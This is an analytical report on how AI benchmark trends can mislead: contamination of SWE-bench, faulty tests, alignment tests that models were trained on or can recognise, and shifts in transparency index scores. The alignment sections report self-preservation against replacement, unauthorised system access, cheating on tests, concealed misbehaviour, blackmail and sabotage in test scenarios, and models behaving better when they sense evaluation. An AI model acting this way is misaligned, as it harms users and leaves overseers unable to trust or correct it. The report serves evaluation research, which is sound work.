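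OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to reveal what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the key lines of one fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for hints, and staff read the examples OpenAI published.

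These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks. They do not show how many points this added, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recite. The recitations alone are therefore not enough to support OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores.

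### How leaks and faulty tests interact

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and progress close to that ceiling would look slower than it was. In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, cutting the failure rate by about a quarter. On the other 418 tasks alone, the same results would be a rise from 90% to 97%, cutting the failure rate by more than two thirds.

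Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9%. Even if it solved all of the other 418 tasks, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 that the engineers had found faulty. Memorization could explain this. Leaked answers help most on tasks with faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name that a narrow test requires.

Let u be the share of tasks with tests that reject correct work, s the model's success rate on the sound tasks and m its success rate on the faulty ones. Then

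score = (1 − u)·s + u·m

If 16.4% of tasks are faulty (u = 0.164) and a model passes 96% of the sound tasks (s = 0.96) but none of the faulty ones, it scores 80%. If the next model does equally well on the sound tasks but passes 80% of the faulty ones through memorization, it scores 93%. The score can therefore rise 13 points with no improvement in programming.

The ceiling may be higher, though. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, which would put the highest legitimate score at 90% to 95%. The two groups of reviewers probably differed in how strictly they judged tasks, and a very good programmer may guess some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code.

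Uncertainty about the benchmark's ceiling makes any conversion from scores to other scales unreliable. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% into an increase in time horizon from 6 to 34 hours, but cautioned that without a known ceiling the resulting horizons "could really be anything".

The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected many AI patches that passed the tests. Solutions leaked in the tasks themselves also raise scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose text or comments gave away the solution.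 A model can use such a hint without having seen the task in training.

### Ways to test for contamination

The most direct test for leaked items is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large collections of web text, reports finding SWE-bench items in such collections. But outsiders cannot search the leading companies' private data, and finding an item does not show that it raised a model's score.

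In its April 2026 safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the model's training data. Anthropic then altered 100 items to change the correct answer while keeping the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered items than on the originals, so memorization probably added little to their original scores.

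Researchers can check benchmark scores by testing models on fresh items of matched difficulty. The classic example is GSM1k, a set of 1,250 school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to check scores on the popular GSM8k benchmark. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, and the team matched them to the GSM8k problems by number of steps and size of answer.

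The new problems closely matched those in GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and another model that had not been trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did worse on the new problems. The first version of the paper reported drops in accuracy of up to 13%, and a later version reported drops of up to 8%. Models from the Phi and Mistral families showed drops at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. The effect could therefore distort a ranking of smaller models, but it could not explain the leading models' high scores.

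Zhang and colleagues also doubted that leaked questions were the whole cause. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having been trained on the questions, while the Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few of them, had almost no drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

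A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist when its training data ended. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Claude Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and Anthropic reports that the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But contests vary in difficulty, so this score cannot simply be added to a trend based on earlier years' contests.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites a finding by SWE-bench's creators that a task's difficulty was unrelated to its date. That check is no longer much use on the Verified set, because most of the fixes are from before 2023 and nearly all leading models have later training cutoffs.

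In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) checked whether the fix for each SWE-bench Verified task was still in the project's code at a model's training cutoff. If later programmers had removed or rewritten the fix, a model trained on a recent copy of the code was less likely to have seen it. They also prompted each model with distinctive pieces of code to test whether it had trained on the project. For most of the leading models, these checks left 174 of the 500 tasks as probably clean.

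The ten best entries on the leaderboard in October 2025 scored 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks, in relative terms. The top entry's score dropped from 78.8% to 74.7%. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, the drops were 20% or more, but those figures are based on very few tasks. The top entry solved 9 of 25 clean tasks and 10 of 17 probably leaked ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since code that programmers later rewrote may have been harder to fix.

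Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop in score from all tasks to clean tasks shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025. At that rate, a 2023 model that scored 10% on all tasks would score 5.75% on the clean ones. Between that model and the top entry of October 2025, the score rises by 68.8 points on all tasks and 69 points on clean tasks. Leaks of this kind inflated both the early and late scores but explain almost none of the rise.

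This is evidence against OpenAI's view that exposure increasingly drives the scores, but it isn't conclusive. The gap would also have shrunk if newer models had learned the "clean" fixes elsewhere, such as from old copies of the code, and the data end before the jump to 93.9%.

The main evidence on whether memorization explains Claude Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified comes from Anthropic, which made both models. Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate how likely it was that each patch had been copied from memory, then dropped every task on which any compared model's patch seemed to have been memorized. At its main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each of three SWE-bench versions and reduced Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points, leaving a lead of at least 9.6 points on Verified.

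The method can catch copied wording, but it could miss a model that remembers a required function name and writes the rest itself. Anthropic says the model made similar gains on private benchmarks. Memorization is a less likely explanation for those gains, though outsiders would find them harder to check.

### When public and private tasks give different results

Comparing public with private tasks seems simpler, because a model has had no chance to see the private ones. METR tried this on its own suite, where 34 of the 228 tasks are public. When it excluded the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some rose. But the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

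The newer model did unusually well on exactly the tasks available online, which looks like clear contamination. METR therefore compared it with its predecessor on the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not mastered. Four of these come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model has to optimise something, such as a program or a training method.

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
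|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Other: find a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Other: "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

The RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. The model also did particularly well on other optimisation problems. METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a time horizon.

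All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks removed all of RE-Bench. This changed the kind of work in the suite as well as the model's possible exposure to the tasks. Suppose a new model solves 80% of optimisation tasks and 50% of all others, whether or not it has seen them. If the public tasks are all optimisation and the private ones are all something else, the model scores 30 points higher on the public tasks without any contamination. An older model that solved 50% of both kinds would show no gap, so the gap would first appear with the new model, as it would if the tasks had leaked.

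A better test would use private optimisation tasks of similar length. If Claude Opus 4.6 did as well on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. It would still be possible, because private tasks that happen to be easier can hide the benefit of having seen the public ones.

The 40% drop matters less for the long-run trend than its size suggests. Leaving out the public tasks barely changes the other models' horizons, and the rise since 2023 is many times larger than 5% or 10%. The size of the latest increase is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes before METR corrected its curve fitting, so 12 hours is more than double that, while 7 hours 11 minutes is clearly less than double.

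### The coding trend on newer benchmarks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro*, from the data company Scale AI. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 projects. Some are public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and some are private commercial projects from start-ups. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best models scored about 23% on its public set, compared with over 70% on Verified.

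Scores on this benchmark then rose quickly too, from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A change of harness may explain at least part of the rise. The first figure is GPT-5's launch score in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which used the same harness for every model. Scale AI later wrote that its original limits had held models back, and it began new runs with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns. OpenAI did not name the harness behind the 80.3%.

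Anthropic's figures give a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on the public tasks in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April. Even if the memory filter reduced that lead by the full 3.5 points, about 21 points would remain. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model about three months ahead of trend on SWE-Bench Pro, though it warns of possible memorisation, and only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro may therefore exaggerate how far Mythos is ahead of trend, but the other benchmarks also show it ahead.

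SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement for Verified, also had faulty items. In an audit that Verdent's *What is SWE-Bench Pro* dates to 8 July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4%, and a review by five engineers per flagged task found 34.1%. Some of the tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes, so the faults can raise scores as well as lower them. If every broken task rejected correct work, a model could not legitimately score above about 70%, but the best model had scored above 80%. OpenAI had found less leakage than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

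Scale AI released a second version with 642 checked tasks on 22 September, according to Morph, a software vendor that tracks the scores. Morph also lists a company-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but says that Scale AI's own leaderboards had not changed between 9 July and late October. A score on the 642 tasks is not directly comparable with the earlier scores, which started at 23.3%. If all 642 tasks were kept unchanged from the original 731, researchers can recalculate the earlier scores from the old task-by-task results. If Scale AI repaired some of them, the older models will need rescoring or rerunning.

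## Alignment tests that models were trained on or can recognise

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, especially when it has a chance to do harm. In the best-known one, the model handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down, and the testers count how often it blackmails him. Models have done much better on such tests since early 2025.

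As with coding benchmarks, a model may do well on an alignment test because its training included something very similar. It may also behave better because it recognises that the company in the test is fictional and that someone is probably watching.

### Three series that show improvement

In 2025, Anthropic tested leading models from several companies in the blackmail scenario and found all of them surprisingly likely to choose blackmail. It later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in September 2025, reports that across about 52,000 prompts per model, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently crossed ethical lines, while Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice.

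The result of two cases in 52,000 comes from prompts that were variations on only three basic scenarios. It is good evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in those scenarios, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a different one.

The second series comes from automated behavioural audits, which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better than the Claude 4 models released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored better still.

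Progress was less steady in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall, but more often in some ways. Claude Mythos Preview improved on nearly every measure. Anthropic then ranked Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview, called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, and described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

The audit itself also changed over this period. According to hugobowne's summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic had always used a version of its previous leading model, with fewer safeguards, as auditor and judge. The auditor and judge therefore changed with each new generation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself in these roles, and the trends in the scores were consistent. This is a useful check, although both are Claude models. *Construct validity of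 Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

The third series comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which told models, or let them discover, that they would be replaced, and counted how often they acted to preserve their current state.

| Series | Reported change | Did older models take the same version? |
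|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios | From frequent misbehaviour in the Claude 4 models to 2 cases in about 52,000 for Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| Automated audits | Improvement in most new Claude models, with some setbacks | For Mythos Preview, yes, but auditors and judges changed between system cards |
| UK AI Security Institute's replacement scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1 | Yes |

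The older and newer models in the first and third series were given the same tests, so a change of scorer or scenarios cannot explain the fall. Joining audit scores from different system cards would splice together different measurements, and Leike does not say whether the same auditor tested every model on his chart.

### The case that models really improved

In early 2025, companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or deceived people, and Leike feared that more of this training would make the problem worse. By January 2026, he thought developers had shown that they could keep the problem under control.

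He supports his argument with improvements in the audits and in scores on fixed tests, and with users' impressions, which pointed the same way. He also notes that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and he puts GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5. He found that simple changes to training had large effects, which could plausibly explain the improvement.

Leike considered whether the models had merely become better at recognising tests. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that made the model much more aware of being evaluated. The finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness were the main reason for good scores, removing a source of it should have made the scores worse. Leike concludes that awareness has a small effect compared with the progress, but he does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

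Mowshowitz (2025) adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that Sonnet 4.5 improved even on tests that are indistinguishable from ordinary requests. A model could meet identical situations in real use.

Leike writes that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This is weaker evidence than the rest of his case because Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test.

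### What happens when training resembles the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes that training and the experiments around it. The work mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose basic training predated Anthropic's report on the blackmail scenario, so neither model could have learned about the scenario from it.

The team used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. Each gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competitor. The team trained Sonnet 4 only on responses in which the model did not act unethically, then measured Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

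The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very close to the test, but this cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Better examples had a much larger effect. To produce them, the team added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, collected its responses, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses resisted the temptation and explained why giving in would be wrong.

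| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

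The last row used very different examples. In each, a user facing a dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model had no tools and faced no temptation of its own. Training on these examples produced the same score as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

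Kutasov and colleagues then ran the models through an older version of the automated audit, which covers many other situations. Training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour there. The model trained on those scenarios and the model trained on advice had looked equally good on the three original tests, but the one trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

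The quality of the advice also mattered, not just its focus on ethics. In one step of producing it, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the team skipped this step, misbehaviour on the tests rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. This training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training the model still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. A chart of blackmail rates would therefore exaggerate the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and show almost no improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, where the other evidence suggests a large one.

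The blackmail test became more informative again when Anthropic stopped training on close copies of it. Opus 4.5, which was trained without those copies, had a blackmail rate of 0%. But Anthropic had by then used the test to choose between training methods, and choosing the method with the lowest blackmail rate can favour methods that happen to suit the test. The separate audits are valuable partly because they can catch this.

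### Does alignment training carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Neither closely resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large training set that combined the two. In another experiment, with a small Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

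Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before giving them examples of it. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values if the documents differed. The method substantially reduced misbehaviour such as blackmail.

Training aimed at benchmarks can have wider benefits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the model on several safety benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for several benchmarks at once may have favoured methods that worked broadly, whereas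 Anthropic's first attempt had concentrated on one kind of scenario.

Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic, writing in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement rather than an experiment, but it comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which has access to the models and studies what happens inside them. It is also more recent than the results of Kutasov and colleagues.

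The findings are compatible, since the effects of training on the advice data and the constitution documents generalised, but those of training on test-like scenarios did not. To interpret a falling misbehaviour rate, a forecaster therefore needs to know what the company trained the model on. Outsiders can rarely find this out. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its use of test-like scenarios more than seven months after releasing Sonnet 4.5.

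### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Opus 4.1.

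Testers can also ask a model directly whether a situation is a test or real use. When the UK institute did this, it found Sonnet 4.5 no better at telling the two apart than earlier models. The earlier models could apparently recognise tests about as well, but seldom said so unprompted. A count of unprompted remarks therefore depends on both how well a model recognises tests and how readily it mentions them, and training can change either.

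Other methods examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent information as it works. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect signs in the activations that the model represents the situation as a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information in the activations. Applying this method to Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

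The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording, so the descriptions are not a direct transcript of a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

Both kinds of evidence suggest that awareness is common in recent models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. But the measurements do not always agree. Claude Opus 4.8's stated awareness rose in Anthropic's own tests but fell in tests with Petri, an open-source auditing tool (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.8*). Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong.

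Counting how often models mention being tested may become less useful as models change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may have recognised fewer of them or written down less of its reasoning.

### How much of the improvement awareness explains

The UK institute found that the share of runs in which the model did not mention a test fell from 96.5% for Sonnet 4 to 83.4% for Sonnet 4.5. If neither model ever acted to preserve itself after mentioning a test, and both behaved the same in all other runs, the extra mentions would have reduced the overall rate of self-preservation by roughly 14%. The institute measured a fall of 47%.

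Stated awareness could still explain more than 14% if Sonnet 4.5 noticed the test mainly in scenarios where it would otherwise have misbehaved. Unstated awareness could explain even more. Apollo found no strategic deception in its tests of the model, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models on some tasks. It could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible, because in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness.

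Researchers can test this more directly by weakening a model's awareness of being tested and repeating the test. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, it found internal patterns associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read the blackmail emails. Researchers then used activation steering to suppress these patterns while the model was working. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

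Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested lowered some of the measured rates. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with Opus 4.6 and found a modest increase in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer, but little effect on other tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic also found only modest effects on behaviour in Sonnet 5.

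These experiments are better evidence than a count of remarks, but they can still mismeasure the effect of awareness. A pattern that helps a model spot tests by responding to suspicious content may also help it recognise users with bad intentions. Suppressing the pattern would then make the model easier to misuse even outside tests, and the experiment would overstate the effect of awareness. It would understate the effect if the model had other ways of recognising tests that the researchers had not found.

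### Why the same wording can measure something else

Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, r1 its misbehaviour rate in those runs and r0 its rate in the others. Its score is

misbehaviour rate = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test runs it recognises as tests and 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the runs, its overall misbehaviour rate is 18.2%. If the next model behaves the same way in each case but recognises 60% of the runs, its rate is 9.2%, about half as high on an identical test. In real use, where neither model thinks it is being tested, both would misbehave 20% of the time.

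All nine points of that fall count as model change, but the test now mostly measures how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. People who use the test want to know how the model behaves the rest of the time.

Awareness can also hide progress. Suppose the third model in the series recognises only 20% of the runs and misbehaves in 8% of the rest. The rate on the chart falls by about a quarter, from 9.2% to 6.8%, while the rate in unrecognised situations falls by 60%. Opus 4.5 may be a real example, since Leike reports that both its awareness and its misbehaviour fell.

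Anthropic left the full results for the blackmail scenarios and similar ones out of its system card for Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, because it decided that the model's ability to recognise this test had made it unusable. The model often said it was being tested in all three of the basic scenarios. Anthropic expected it to have recognised the other prompts too, even when it didn't say so, because they were so similar. A chart based only on published figures will have a gap at Haiku 4.5, which is more informative than the very low number that might otherwise have been there.

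The high rates at the start of the series are also hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues think that the older models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as a fictional AI would. Sonnet 4 was considerably more willing to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, the early scores partly measured how models continue a story, and the danger in ordinary use was lower than the blackmail rates implied. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had never seen Claude do anything comparably egregious in the real world. The UK institute warned that its figures were useful for comparing models but not for estimating rates in normal use.

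### When fewer visible faults could be a bad sign

After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon depended on how the testers scored its cheating, METR raised a related concern that training a model against its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model this way. The model had also concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these obvious faults, which suggested that it would also detect more dangerous tendencies.

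METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in measured faults could therefore reflect either safer models or better concealment. But if both many faults and few faults always counted as warnings, no score could be evidence of safety. Good scores are convincing when they come from situations that the company did not train on and that the model could not have recognised as tests.

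Different explanations for a falling rate lead to different predictions about such situations:

| Explanation for the fall | New audit scenarios | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better in general | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour falls |
| Training resembled the original test | Little change | Little change |
| The model recognises tests | Misbehaviour falls if the audit is recognisable | Little change |
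| The model hides its faults better | Visible misbehaviour falls | Visible misbehaviour falls |

Testing models in new scenarios and observing them in real use can distinguish between the first three explanations, but cannot by themselves rule out the fourth. METR says that ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a model's release.

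There is still little evidence from real use. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had an older model check about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions while staff used it for programming. The check found a low level of concerning behaviour and no increase compared with earlier models, but Anthropic did not report a decrease comparable to the sharp fall in the blackmail rate. Misbehaviour in real use may be too rare for a decrease to show. If one action in 10,000 is concerning, a sample of 100,000 should contain about ten concerning actions. A model that misbehaves half as often should produce about five, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

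Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 through internal use and in simulated workplaces that it believed the model could not tell apart from real ones. Mowshowitz reports that the results looked good. This is the right kind of test if that belief is correct. Tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Sonnet 5's internal activity, so testers would do well to check each simulation for the same problem before relying on it.

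New scenarios have also revealed problems that the old ones missed. After reporting progress on the blackmail test, Anthropic published case studies from other simulated workplaces in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. The researchers had searched widely for failures, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for a trend. They show, however, that a score near zero on the original scenarios did not rule out other kinds of misconduct.

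Some of the misconduct has happened outside simulations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. All of them occurred during cybersecurity testing, with some of the models' usual safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 had done better on the behavioural audit than almost every earlier Claude model.

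## Company transparency scores and AI incident counts

Public databases of AI incidents also provide evidence from real use, and people often quote their yearly totals as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous. Another popular series scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Both describe events or institutions rather than model outputs, so nobody can check a trend by rerunning an old model. In these series, a measurement change usually means that different people gathered the information, that they looked harder, or that the list of companies changed.

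### Three editions of the transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it satisfies by publishing information such as the size of its training data. The score covers one flagship model per company.

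For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers searched for public information themselves. They said later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), changed both the indicators and how information was gathered.

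| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7 reports, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The list of companies changed too. In 2024, Cohere and Inflection declined to take part, while Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer joined. In 2025, Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Stability AI left, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added. Only six companies appear in all three editions.

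| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean of the six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The mean score for these six companies rose by 18 points and then fell by 11, ending 7 points above its 2023 level. The mean for the whole index rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. Individual scores among the six moved in different directions over the two years, with AI21 Labs gaining 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23.

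### Why the average rose in 2024

Changes in which companies took part explain little of the rise. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the 21-point gain for the whole index. The indicators and the standard for awarding a point stayed the same, so they explain none of the rise.

Most of the rise came from information that companies published for the first time, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company and added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Without those points, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, or 7 points above the 2023 mean. The index's papers do not break down the remaining 7 points, which probably reflect the new companies, information that companies had published on their own since the first edition, and facts that the 2023 search had missed.

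The 2023 search may have missed a lot of information. When the researchers compiled six reports themselves in 2025, they also had an AI agent search. The agent found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Not all of it would have earned a point, but the result suggests that scores based on a search depend on how thorough it is.

The new disclosures gave the public more information. AI21 Labs and Writer, for instance, revealed the carbon emissions from building their models. But the companies made these disclosures while filling in the index's form, so they were also an effect of the procedure. Scores would probably have risen less if the index had relied on a second web search instead.

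Three companies submitted the same model in both years, so a change of model cannot explain the changes in their scores. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, but Meta gained only 6 and OpenAI 1, so writing its own report evidently did not guarantee a company a large gain.

Some of the gains came from companies that had little to disclose. The average score for transparency about data workers, who write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Three developers said they used no outside data workers, and the other 11 averaged 36%.

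### Why it fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's annual AI Index report, presents the fall in average transparency scores under a heading that describes AI companies as less transparent than before. Stanford University (2025) announced the same averages but noted that the criteria had changed. The list of companies also changed, and readers can isolate its effect using the published scores.

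| Companies and year | Mean score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 | 57.9 | – |
| The nine that stayed, 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
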